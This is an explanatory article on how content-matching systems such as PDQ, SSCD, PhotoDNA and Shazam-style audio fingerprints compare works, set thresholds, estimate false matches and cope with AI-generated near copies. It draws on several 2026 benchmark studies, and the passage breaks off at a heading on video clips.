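# How content-matching systems handle AI-generated near copies

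## What content-matching systems compare and what counts as a near copy

A content-matching system is software that compares an image, recording, video or text with a registry of known works and reports a match when the two are similar enough. Online platforms use these systems to find copyrighted material and block known illegal images. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) describes YouTube's Content ID, which helps copyright holders manage their works, as one of the earliest examples. It also lists Gmail, Reddit and Discord among the services that use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system, to detect child sexual abuse material. Phone apps that identify a song as it plays work on the same principle.

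Engineers built most content-matching systems to detect copies made by compressing, resizing or trimming a file. Generative AI models can produce pictures, songs and texts that closely resemble an existing work but contain no part of the original file. A matching system may fail to match such an imitation to its source, or may match it to the wrong work. If the imitation was registered first, the system may treat the original as the copy. The risk of each error depends on which features the system compares.

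### From upload to match

When someone uploads a photograph to a social network, the network's software reduces it to a fingerprint, a short code or list of numbers computed so that similar pictures give similar values. The software then looks for the closest fingerprints in a registry of known works and their recorded owners or origins. If the similarity of the best entry passes a fixed threshold, the software reports a match and the platform acts on it, for instance by blocking the upload, sending it to a reviewer or crediting the registered owner. Because the comparison needs only fingerprints, companies can share fingerprints of banned images without sharing the images. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes this use for terrorist propaganda.

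A matching system needs a threshold because it has to accept or reject each possible match, whereas an ordinary search engine can return a ranked list and leave the choice to the user. True copies are rare among the pairs a matching system compares, as Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. Large systems often use a fast search over short fingerprints to produce a shortlist, then run a slower check that compares the shortlisted works in detail.

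### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

The strictest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, a function that reduces a file of any size to a value of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the whole value. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) explains this property, known as the avalanche effect. Comparing two hashes can show, for practical purposes, that the files are identical, but not how much they differ. Saving a JPEG photograph as a PNG breaks the match.

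A perceptual hash is a short bit string designed so that similar inputs give similar strings. Cole illustrates this with PDQ, a 256-bit image hash that Facebook, now Meta, released in 2019. Compressing a sample picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 of the 256 bits. Shrinking the picture changed 10, adding noise to 40% of its pixels changed 14, and trimming it by ten pixels changed 18. The hash of an unrelated picture differed from the original's in 120 bits.

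PDQ reduces an image to 256 bits by discarding information in stages. It shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, keeps only the brightness of each pixel, blurs the result and reduces it to a 64 by 64 grid. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad shifts between light and dark to fine texture. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns and turns each strength into a 1 if it is above their median and a 0 otherwise. Compression mostly damages fine texture, so it tends to leave the broad patterns and the bits derived from them intact.

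To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions where they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. A version with eight strengths instead of 256 can be worked by hand:

| Image | Pattern strengths | Median | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, −4, 6, 1, −7, 3, −2, −5 | −0.5 | 10110100 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 8, −4, 6, −1, −6, 3, 0, −5 | −0.5 | 10100110 | 2 |
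| Unrelated image | 2, 5, −3, 4, −6, −1, 7, −8 | 0.5 | 11010010 | 4 |

Compression altered four of the eight strengths, but only the two near the median crossed it and flipped their bits. With a threshold of two bits, the copy matches and the unrelated image does not. The distances are even because splitting at the median gives every hash as many ones as zeros, so each 1 that becomes a 0 is matched by a 0 that becomes a 1. Eight bits are far too few for real use, since 17 of the 70 possible hashes lie within two bits of any given one.

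The full PDQ hashes of two unrelated images differ on average in 128 bits, half of the total. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, used the threshold that PDQ's developers recommend for a confident match, a difference of 30 bits or fewer. PDQ also produces a quality score that flags images too uniform to give a useful hash.

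### Learned, audio and text fingerprints

PDQ's designers chose its steps by hand, but a neural network can learn from examples which changes to ignore. SSCD, a model by Pizzi and colleagues at Meta, turns an image into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The system compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which it computes by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up the products. With two numbers instead of 512, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

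Training requires no human labels. From each batch of 4,096 images the training program makes two altered copies of every image, using crops, flips, colour changes, blur, compression, and pasted text or emoji. For a copy i and its sibling j, the basic training loss is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity, k runs over everything in the batch except i, and τ is a constant, 0.05 in SSCD. The loss falls as siblings move together and everything else moves away. A second term penalises any embedding that sits very near one from a different source image. It spreads the embeddings evenly over the available space, so that a similarity of, say, 0.8 means roughly the same for one picture as for another and a single threshold can serve all queries.

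Learned embeddings catch copies that simple hashes miss. *MONET* (2026) describes a text-to-image dataset from which duplicates were first removed with pHash, the older hash that inspired PDQ. A second pass used SSCD, a learned embedding, to look for flips, large crops, colour shifts and substituted backgrounds, and removed another 5.22 million images. It also produced false positives among images made from a common template, at similarities of 0.91 and 0.92. SSCD has a related weakness with images that consist entirely of text, because it is trained to ignore text laid over an image.

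The best-known method for matching music is the one Wang developed for the song-recognition service Shazam and described in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*. It starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment, and keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than those around them. Peaks survive noise and phone compression better than other features. The algorithm then pairs each peak with several later ones and stores the two frequencies in each pair and the time between them.

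Searching for pairs of peaks is much faster than searching for single peaks, because a pair is far more distinctive, but a pair survives only if both of its peaks do. If noise destroys half of the peaks at random, a given pair has a one in four chance of surviving. Pairing each peak with ten others makes up for this, because the chance that a peak survives along with at least one partner is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), almost the same as the 0.5 chance for a single peak.

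The algorithm scores a track by counting the pairs that match it at the same time offset. Suppose that pairs heard 1, 2.5 and 4 seconds into a phone recording also occur 61, 62.5 and 64 seconds into a registered track. All three have an offset of 60 seconds, so the track scores three. Chance matches with a wrong track scatter over many offsets. Wang reports that a heavily corrupted 15-second sample can be matched when only 1 to 2% of its pairs survive. Because the timing must match so closely, the method identifies a particular recording rather than a song. It can pick the right performance out of several that listeners cannot tell apart, and Wang did not expect it to recognise live versions of a registered song.

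Text matching can compare overlapping word sequences, called shingles. Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997), in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, ignore formatting and capitalization and list every run of a fixed number of consecutive words. The resemblance of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles across both. With runs of three, "the cat sat on the mat" has four shingles and "the cat sat on the old mat" has five. They share three out of six different shingles, so their resemblance is 0.5. Inserting "old" removes one shingle and adds two. A paraphrase that changes a word in every run shares no shingles with the original, even if it keeps the meaning. Storing every shingle of every web page would take too much space, so the system keeps a sketch of a few hundred bytes per document and estimates the resemblance from that.

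### Five kinds of near copy

A near copy is a work that closely resembles an earlier one. The most common kind is a processed copy, which is the same picture or recording after compression, resizing, trimming, a brightness change or the addition of a logo. Most processed copies fit the description given by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who judge two images perceptually similar when colour, structure and content stay essentially the same and any added noise is minor.

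An AI-edited copy keeps most of the original and replaces a part. A model might remove a person from a photograph and fill the gap with invented background, or change the words in one line of a song. A good fingerprint should still match the copy to its source, but the tolerance that makes this match possible also hides the edit. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) therefore treats finding the original and locating the edited region as separate tasks.

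In an AI-regenerated copy, a model produces the whole work again from the original. An image model can add noise to a photograph and reconstruct it, so that the result looks the same but every pixel is new. A voice model can sing a registered song again, and a language model can rewrite an article sentence by sentence. Such copies are hard to classify under the definitions that matching relies on. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional image source. They wrote that rule with edits in mind, and it doesn't settle whether a regenerated image is a copy, because the new image is derived from the source but contains none of its pixels.

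Some near copies are made independently rather than derived from the original, as when two tourists photograph the same monument from the same spot or two shops fill in the same advertising template. Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that SSCD may match different photographs of one landmark as copies. Generative models make it harder to distinguish regenerated work from independent work. If a model responds to a short text prompt with a picture very like a registered one, whether the new picture is independent may depend on whether the registered one was in the model's training data, which the user usually cannot know.

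The last kind consists of works that somebody has altered to avoid or trigger a match. To avoid a match, an attacker changes a registered work slightly, until its fingerprint moves past the threshold but the picture still looks the same to people. To forge a match, the attacker changes an unrelated work until its fingerprint is close to that of a chosen registry entry. The forged picture may look nothing like its target, in which case only their fingerprints are similar.

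### Four questions behind one score

Users of a matching system often read its single score as an answer to several different questions. The easiest question is whether two files are identical, which a cryptographic hash can determine. A perceptual hash cannot, because two different files can have a distance of zero. When Dalins and colleagues converted police evidence images to randomly chosen file formats, about 95% of the conversions left the PDQ hash unchanged.

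Perceptual fingerprints are meant for determining whether two files contain the same work, but the answer depends on what the registry counts as a work. For Shazam, a work is one recording, so another performance of the same song is a different item. For a music publisher, it may be the composition, whoever performs it. Kazempourradi and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a catalogue of product photographs, where learned fingerprints often linked recoloured versions of one design. Those links are correct if the user wants to know whether the artwork is the same, but not if they are tracing the history of a particular file.

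One work derives from another if a person or a model used the earlier work to make the later one. Similarity is evidence of derivation, and it is stronger evidence when coincidence is unlikely. Some matches that Shazam's users reported as wrong turned out, on inspection, to be cases where one track had sampled or plagiarised the other. Similar pictures of a famous monument, however, suggest that the photographers worked independently, since thousands of people could have taken the same picture.

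A content-matching system cannot work out who owns a work from its content. It reads the owner's name from a registry entry that someone has made. If that entry is false, every match returns the wrong owner, however accurate the fingerprint is.

### Why a score has no direction

The measures described so far give the same result in whichever order two works are compared. This is true of the number of bits that differ between two hashes, the dot product of two embeddings, and the shingles two texts share. A score alone therefore cannot show which work came first. If a model made picture B from picture A, the pair would get the same score as if the model had made A from B.

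Some measures do depend on the order in which two works are compared, but they still don't show which work came first. The shingle method, besides resemblance, can measure containment, the fraction of one text's shingles that also occur in the other. In the example above, the containment of the shorter cat sentence in the longer one is 3/4, and that of the longer in the shorter is 3/5. If a whole poem appears in a novel, its containment is 1 whether the poem is an extract from the novel or the novelist quoted an older poem. SSCD has an optional correction that subtracts the query's average similarity to a set of background images from each score. Swapping the query and the registry entry can then change the result, but only because the two play different roles in the search.

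*Finding near-duplicate documents*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, points out that near-duplication is not transitive, so A may match B and B may match C while A and C fall outside the threshold. In the eight-bit example, the code 00101110 differs from the compressed copy by two bits and from the original by four. A work that is edited several times can therefore stop matching its source, even though each version matches the one before.

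An investigator needs more than a similarity score to work out the order in which versions were made. Researchers in image phylogeny try to reconstruct the series of edits that led from an initial image to a final one. Dated files and publication records can also help. A registration date is weaker evidence because a work may be registered long after it was created.

### Three errors

A missed match occurs when the system does not connect a derived work to its source. Dalins and colleagues found that cropping less than 5% of an image, a loss a viewer would hardly notice, could cause a missed match in PDQ by pushing the hash beyond the 30-bit limit.

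A false match links a work to a registry entry it was not derived from. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that Apple's perceptual hash NeuralHash assigns exactly the same value to some photographs of visibly different faces. They call this a natural collision because nobody altered the photographs to cause it.

In a reversed attribution, the system correctly links two works but treats the original as a copy of its imitation. Suppose a songwriter posts a demo without registering it, and somebody else feeds the demo to a music model, registers the output and claims ownership. When the songwriter uploads the finished song, the system matches it to the imitation and credits the wrong person. The fingerprint may have worked perfectly, since the error comes from the order of registration. A more accurate measure of similarity would make the system credit the wrong person more reliably.

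### Records that travel with the content

Other techniques attach the missing history to the content. Under C2PA, an industry standard for content provenance, a publisher can add a manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A cryptographic hash ties the manifest to the exact file, so re-encoding the file or taking a screenshot breaks the link. A soft binding lets someone who has such a copy find the manifest again. It can be a fingerprint, which the reader looks up in a registry, or a watermark, a hidden signal that the publisher adds before release and a detector later reads. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two. A watermark needs no similarity search, but someone can remove it, and it does not help with works that were never marked. A fingerprint works for existing archives and leaves the content unchanged, but each lookup can return the wrong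 entry and attach another work's history to the file.

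## How thresholds and registry size determine the number of false matches

Even a tiny risk of a false match per comparison can produce many wrong matches, because a large platform compares millions of uploads with every entry in its registry. Before running any experiment, a platform can calculate how rare errors must be for most matches to be correct.

### Two false-match rates

The pair-level false-match rate, p, is the probability that the system reports a match between an unrelated query and a single registry entry. The query-level false-match rate is the probability that an unregistered query matches at least one entry in the whole registry. In face recognition, the established names for the corresponding rates are "false match rate" for comparing two photographs and "false positive identification rate" for searching a gallery (*Peepers & Pixels*, 2025).

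With N entries in the registry and an average pair-level rate of p, an unregistered query produces Np false matches on average. The query-level rate is at most min(1, Np), because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. This bound holds even if the comparisons are not independent, as Kazempourradi and colleagues point out.

With N = 10 million entries and a false-match probability of p = 10⁻⁹ per comparison, an unregistered query returns an average of Np = 0.01 false matches. If those matches occur independently, just under 1% of unregistered queries match something. If they come in groups of five, perhaps because the registry holds five versions of one poster, the average is the same, but only 0.2% of queries match anything, and each of those returns five wrong entries.

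An error rate can mislead by a factor as large as the number of registry entries if it doesn't specify whether it applies to each comparison or each upload. In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and found no explanation there of how he had reached it. With a registry of ten million entries, that rate would produce one false match for every 5,000 unregistered uploads if it applies to each comparison of an upload with an entry, or one for every 50 billion if it applies to each upload.

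### A day's matches on a hypothetical platform

Suppose a hypothetical platform receives a million uploads a day, of which 1,000 are copies of registered works, and its system finds 60% of those copies, giving 600 true matches. If the registry has ten million entries and the probability of a false match, p, is 10⁻⁹ per comparison, the other 999,000 uploads produce about 10,000 false matches, or about 17 for every true one. Lowering p to 10⁻¹¹ cuts the false matches to about 100.

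| Registry entries | Pair-level rate p | Copies uploaded a day | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 600 | 9,990 | 6% |
| 10 million | 10⁻¹¹ | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹¹ | 1,000 | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| 10 million | 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,900 | 38% |

The share of matches that are true depends on the platform as much as on the fingerprint. Even with the same software, it falls when the registry grows and rises when copies make up more of the uploads. The false-match column is an upper limit for a system that reports only the best match for each upload, because such a system returns at most one wrong entry per upload.

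The table makes the lower rates look better than they would be in practice, because it keeps detection at 60% throughout. An engineer normally lowers p by raising the similarity threshold, which also excludes some true copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered the pair-level rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, detection by SSCD, the learned copy detector, fell from 71.2% to 69.7%. Detection by DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image embedding, fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. If detection on the hypothetical platform dropped to 50% at p = 10⁻¹¹, the system would report 500 true matches and 100 false ones a day. It would miss 100 more copies a day than at 60% detection, but 83% of its matches would be true.

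### The fair-coin model

For a perceptual hash, an engineer can calculate p without testing a single image by assuming that each bit behaves like an independent toss of a fair coin. Two unrelated hashes of n bits then agree at any given position half the time, and the chance that they differ in at most t positions is

P = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, t)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d positions out of n. With eight bits and a limit of two, this gives (1 + 8 + 28) ÷ 256, or about 14%. With PDQ's 256 bits and a limit of 31, which Kazempourradi and colleagues applied to video frames, it gives about 10⁻³⁷. A registry of ten million entries and a million uploads a day would then produce about 10⁻²⁴ false matches a day, which is to say none, ever.

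In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) propose a registry in which the makers of image generators store a 96-bit learned hash of every output, and they use the coin formula to compute its false-match rate. To bring the hash closer to the formula's assumption, they first apply PCA whitening, which recombines the network's features so that they are uncorrelated across the training images. But these features can still depend on each other in other ways, and they may be correlated within a narrower group of images, such as portraits. The formula therefore gives the false-match rate for an ideal hash, and only a test on real images can show how close the actual hash comes to that rate.

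### Why real works match more often

The coin model fits typical pairs of images well but the closest pairs very badly. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. Across these roughly 50 million pairs, PDQ distances averaged 128 bits, as the model predicts, with a standard deviation of 8.2 bits, close to the predicted 8. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, whereas the model predicts about 84. They had removed only exact duplicate files, so that pair may have been two versions of one photograph. Even so, false matches come entirely from the closest pairs, and the model's good fit to typical pairs is no evidence that it fits the closest ones.

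One reason for the excess is that individual bits are not equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a bit is 1 with probability q, two unrelated works agree on it with probability q² + (1 − q)². This probability is 0.5 for an unbiased bit and 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80% of portraits. If all 96 bits of a hash were that biased, the chance of two identical hashes would rise from about 10⁻²⁹ to about 10⁻¹⁶. In Apple's NeuralHash, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that 30 of the 96 bits took one value in more than 65% of face photographs, while no bit did so in photographs without people.

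The bits also depend on each other. If they came in pairs that always had the same value, a 96-bit hash would distinguish works no better than a 48-bit one. In images of faces, about 14% of NeuralHash's bit pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise both effects as an equivalent length, the number of fair, independent bits that would produce as many collisions as they observed. For unblurred faces, NeuralHash's 96 bits are equivalent to about 31, and PhotoDNA's 1,152 to between 29 and 34, depending on the threshold. Thirty-one fair bits correspond to a pair-level rate, p, of roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying p by the collection size, N, gives the approximate chance that an image's value collides with another. They estimate that 0.06% of NeuralHash values would collide with the value of a different face in a collection of a million, 0.55%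 in ten million and 5.5% in 100 million. These projections extrapolate from 24 colliding images to collections hundreds of times larger, and they assume that every image is a face, but they are still a better guide than the coin model, which predicts no collisions at any of these sizes.

Real works also cluster because people photograph the same subjects and follow the same layout conventions. *MONET* reports groups of unrelated images whose 64-bit pHash values differed by a single bit, because the hash captures little beyond overall colour and coarse layout. If each bit were set by a fair coin toss, a given pair would be that close about four times in 10¹⁸. McKeown and Buchanan deliberately produced a similar effect by adding the same black border to every photograph. With Blockhash, which compares the brightness of image blocks, the average distance between unrelated pictures fell from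 126 bits out of 256 to 84.

In a clustered collection, a larger registry is more likely to contain a close lookalike of any given query. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews face recognition research showing that, as a gallery grows, the similarity scores of wrong faces rise while those of the right faces barely change. Generative models could speed this up if people register their output in bulk, since pictures made from similar prompts would probably cluster around popular subjects and styles. N and p would then both rise. If the registry's size and average pair-level rate both doubled, each query would produce four times as many false matches.

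### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

In practice, some unrelated works score higher than some copies, so any threshold will make errors. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the scores for each of four kinds of upload follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary copies average 0.8, and the best registry match for an unrelated upload averages 0.4. AI regenerations of registered works, which a good system should match, and independent AI lookalikes, which it should not, both average 0.6.

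| Threshold | Ordinary copies missed | Unrelated works matched | AI regenerations missed | Independent AI lookalikes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 0.1% | 84% | 16% |

A threshold of 0.6 is a tolerable compromise for separating ordinary copies from unrelated works. The AI-made works score between those two groups, and no threshold can separate regenerations from lookalikes, because any change that catches more regenerations also matches just as many lookalikes. The example is a worst case, since it gives both kinds of AI-made work identical scores. A better fingerprint might score them differently.

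The same trade-off appears in working systems. Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA's threshold, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested two distance limits that earlier researchers had recommended. Loosening the limit from 150 to 175 reduced missed matches among near-identical face photographs from 24.1% to 17.8%, but raised the estimated share of false matches in a collection of 100 million images from 0.5% to 16%.

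Editing a copy can lower its similarity score into the range that unrelated images also reach. Kazempourradi and colleagues replaced or altered parts of registered images and searched for the originals with SSCD, using a threshold set for a 1% query-level false-match rate. The score passed the threshold in 99% of cases when the edit covered 1% of the picture, but in only 33% when it covered a quarter. Yet across all sizes of edit, SSCD ranked the right original first 98% of the time. The missed copies had therefore usually been matched to the right source, but were rejected because unrelated works could score just as high.

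No threshold can establish which of two matching works is the copy. Np excludes cases where the system credits the imitator instead of the original creator, because p covers only matches between unrelated works. On the hypothetical platform, the system could make this error in some of the 600 true matches, and lowering p to 10⁻¹¹ would do little to prevent it.

### Setting a threshold from works outside the registry

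Since the coin model is unreliable, engineers calibrate thresholds on held-out negatives, which are works they have set aside and know are not in the registry. They search the registry for each negative, record its best score, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores passes. With 1,000 negatives and a target of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. They then check it on a different set of negatives, because a threshold fitted to one sample may do worse on another.

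The number of negatives in a test limits how low a false-match rate it can establish. If the true query-level rate is r, the chance that n independent negatives produce no false match is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of r at which this chance falls to 2.5%. An upper bound of one in a thousand therefore takes 3,688 negatives with no false match, the figure that Kazempourradi and colleagues give. A bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many negatives, so a bound of 1% takes 368, and one in 10,000, the query-level rate in the second row of the platform table, takes about 36,900. If the test produces a single false match, a bound of one in a thousand takes about 5,570 negatives.

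Each negative query is compared with every registry entry, so a test provides far more pairs than queries for measuring false-match rates. In their image test, Kazempourradi and colleagues ran 27,684 calibration queries against 98,985 entries, giving 2.7 billion pairs. They report a pair-level rate only if it implies at least five false pairs among these. A rate of 10⁻⁸ meets this requirement, with 27 expected false pairs, but 10⁻⁹ does not, with fewer than three. Even this large test therefore cannot confirm the higher of the two rates assumed for the hypothetical platform. The pairs are also far from independent, since the queries were 36 versions each of 769 photographs, and versions of one photograph tend to succeed or fail together.

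The video part of the same benchmark shows how inaccurate a calibration can be when it uses few sources. Its 500 calibration queries were 25 versions each of 20 clips, taken from a handful of films. Thresholds set for a query-level false-match rate of 1% falsely matched 3.2% to 6.8% of new negatives, depending on the fingerprint. With so few clips, the uncertainty on those rates reaches 17%.

A calibrated rate also applies only to uploads and registries like those in the test. NeuralHash produced no collisions among photographs without people, so an engineer who calibrated on such pictures would have had no warning of collisions among faces. The rate also depends on what counts as an error, for instance whether two recoloured versions of one product photograph are the same work. If a registry grows tenfold with similar entries, a threshold set for a query-level false-match rate of 1% can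 falsely match up to 10% of unregistered uploads. Calibration done before AI-made lookalikes became common can't be used to estimate how many of them will match.

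## Benchmarks with ordinary edits and with unaltered lookalikes

The error rates in such calculations have to come from tests on real files, and much of the recent evidence comes from two 2026 studies. Kazempourradi and colleagues made ordinary edits to images, recordings and video clips and counted how often fingerprints identified the originals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched large photograph collections for pairs that look different to people but match under Apple's NeuralHash or Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

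### The soft-binding benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues released their benchmark in October 2026 to help provenance services choose a soft binding. It covers 21 fingerprint methods for images, six for audio and eight for video, with 79 kinds of edit in all. The authors work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software. They report that the company developed none of the tested methods. They have published their scripts and the result of every query so that outsiders can check them. The AI model Claude drafted the text and wrote the benchmark's code, and the authors reviewed both.

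The image test uses product photographs from Amazon listings. Its registry has 98,985 entries, of which 5,000 are registered originals and the rest are distractors. The 72,000 queries consist of 2,000 of the originals, each in its untouched form and in 35 edited versions. The edits include compression, cropping, rotation, colour changes, noise, pasted text and screenshots. Two longer chains of edits imitate a social-media upload and a photograph taken of the picture.

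A query counts as detected only if the right original ranks first and its score passes a threshold calibrated on products outside the registry. The main threshold allows a pair-level false-match rate of 10⁻⁷, or about one false match for every hundred unregistered queries at this registry size. Other thresholds were set for a 1% query-level false-match rate and tested on a fresh set of unregistered photographs. Between 0.2% and 1.3% of those queries matched something, so the calibration held up well for images.

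| Method | Type | Right original ranked first | Detected at 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | Learned copy detector | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD | Learned copy detector | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B | General image embedding | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| PDQ with flips and quarter turns | Perceptual hash | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| ISCC Image-Code, 64 bits | Perceptual hash | 55.8% | 42.7% |
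| pHash, 64 bits | Perceptual hash | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| OpenCLIP | General image embedding | 86.4% | 35.6% |

The ISC21 winner placed first in a 2021 copy-detection competition. DINOv2-B is a larger version of DINOv2-S. The ISCC code is an open international standard for content fingerprints. OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, ranks the right original first almost as often as DINOv2-B does, but detects only slightly more than half as many copies. Its scores depend on what a picture shows, so pictures of two different watches can get a high score, and the threshold has to be higher to exclude them.

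At a pair-level false-positive rate of 10⁻⁸, the short 64-bit pHash and ISCC codes detect nothing. Unrelated products share identical codes more often than that rate allows, so even a threshold of zero differing bits would be too loose.

The detection rates are averages that weight all 36 versions of a photograph equally. PDQ would detect far more than 49.5% of copies on a platform where most had only been compressed, and far fewer where most were screenshots. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the percentages, and the results for each kind of edit are the most informative.

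### Which edits defeat which fingerprints

Compression, rescaling and changes of brightness or colour hardly affect any of the methods, but perceptual hashes fail when the picture's geometry changes. After a centred crop that keeps 70% of each side, PDQ never ranks the right original first and the ISCC code does so 12% of the time, compared with 91% for DINOv2-S and 98% for SSCD. PDQ also scores zero after a 15-degree rotation.

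Cropping changes a PDQ hash so much because PDQ describes wave patterns that span the whole frame. When the software resizes a cropped picture to its fixed grid, the remaining content stretches to fill the frame and almost every pattern changes. When McKeown and Buchanan trimmed 5% from each edge of Flickr photographs, an average of 83 of PDQ's 256 bits changed, far more than the usual limit of about 30 for a match. Mirroring changed 127 bits, as many as differ between two unrelated pictures. NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, changed less. The same crop changed about 6 of its 96 bits and mirroring changed 27, whereas unrelated pictures differ in about 48.

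Engineers can repair some of these weaknesses with simple changes. A system can compute PDQ for all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns of a query, which raised detection in the benchmark from 49.5% to 54.6% but does not help with a 15-degree rotation. The ISCC code trims plain borders before it computes anything, so it found every picture with a wide added margin, which no other hash did. But it works from a very small greyscale version of the image, and it ranked the right original first for only 52% of noisy copies, while PDQ did so for all of them.

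Most methods fail on overlays. When a registered picture was pasted at half size onto another photograph, the ISC21 winner ranked the original first 58% of the time. When the picture was placed inside a screenshot template, the rate fell to 18%. Of the methods that a company may use commercially, the best found 21% and 4%, and the hashes found none. These fingerprints summarise the entire frame, so most of each one describes the surrounding picture. A system could compute separate fingerprints for many regions of each image, but this would enlarge the registry and require more comparisons.

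Learned detectors also do best on edits like those in their training data. Kazempourradi and colleagues repeated the image test on part of DISC21, the dataset behind the 2021 competition, and compared methods by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when correct matches rank above wrong ones across all queries. SSCD scored 0.80 on DISC21 and DINOv2-S scored 0.44. On the product photographs the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.76 and 0.70. The DISC21 edits come from the same software library that the makers of SSCD and the ISC21 winner used in training, so published DISC21 scores overstate how much better these detectors do on other material. The licence of the training data also bars commercial use, so DINOv2-B is the best image fingerprint in the benchmark that a provenance company could deploy.

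### Edits to part of a picture

A separate test used 500 registered images with between 1% and 25% of their area altered. Each edit pasted in part of another photograph, copied one area over another, changed colours, replaced text, or removed something and filled the gap. PDQ ranked the right original first for 75% of the edited images, the ISCC code for 50%, and SSCD for 98%. However, when the edit covered a quarter of the picture, SSCD's score passed the threshold for only 33% of images.

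Once a system has found the original, it can line up the two pictures and look for the altered area. The simplest comparison, a blurred difference between pixels, worked best. Its F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the software marks every altered pixel and no others, was 0.93 for replaced text and 0.84 for recolouring. The lowest score, 0.56, was for gaps filled by LaMa, a neural network that generates plausible background, because a good fill of a plain surface changes few pixels. These scores are for cases where the system already has the right original.

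LaMa's fills are the only generative edits in the benchmark, so the detection rates do not cover copies in which an AI model redrew the whole picture. If such a copy keeps the layout and colours of its source, it may behave like a compressed copy, which almost any fingerprint can find. If the model moves or reshapes the subject, the copy may behave more like a crop or a rotation. The benchmark cannot show how often either happens.

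### Recordings after a change of pitch

The audio benchmark applied 20 kinds of edit to 1,000 music tracks and speech recordings registered in an index of 6,350. It had too few unregistered recordings to calibrate a pair-level rate of 10⁻⁷, so its threshold was set for a 1% query-level rate.

| Method | Detected, all edits | Ranked first after a rise of two semitones | Ranked first after simulated re-recording |
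|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP | 86% | 6% | 100% |
| Chromaprint | 70% | 1% | 45% |
| audfprint | 66% | 7% | 85% |
| ISCC Audio-Code, 256 bits | 45% | 1% | 34% |
| CLAP | 39% | 91% | 23% |

NMFP is a neural network that fingerprints music one second at a time. Its makers trained it on the same music archive that supplied the test tracks, which may partly explain its lead. Chromaprint, a widely used open-source program, records how energy is spread across frequency bands, and audfprint pairs spectral peaks much as Shazam does.

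Raising a song's pitch by two semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.12, so a peak at 440 hertz moves to 494. The melody and rhythm are unchanged and a listener would recognise the song at once, but its frequencies no longer match those stored in the registry. In the benchmark's attack tests, a quarter-semitone shift broke the typical match for three of the five methods.

CLAP, an embedding that links sounds with written descriptions, is the exception because it captures the general character of the music. However, moderate white noise cut its success to 17%, and its overall detection is the lowest in the table. These results suggest that AI-made covers would be hard to match. The methods that identify recordings precisely rely on details that a new performance would change, and CLAP, the only method that ignores those details, is poor at detecting ordinary copies. The benchmark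 contains no covers, human or AI-made, so it cannot show whether CLAP would match one to its source.

The methods rank differently on short excerpts than on tracks with background music. Chromaprint and NMFP identified every five-second excerpt, and audfprint identified 92% of them. The ISCC code, which condenses a whole file into one value, identified only 10%. When other music played as loudly as the registered track, Chromaprint's success rate fell to 27%, while audfprint, which matches sparse peaks, still reached 88%. These figures depend heavily on the choice of background music. In two runs with different background tracks, NMFP's success rate was 91% in the second run and about half that in the first.

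### Video clips

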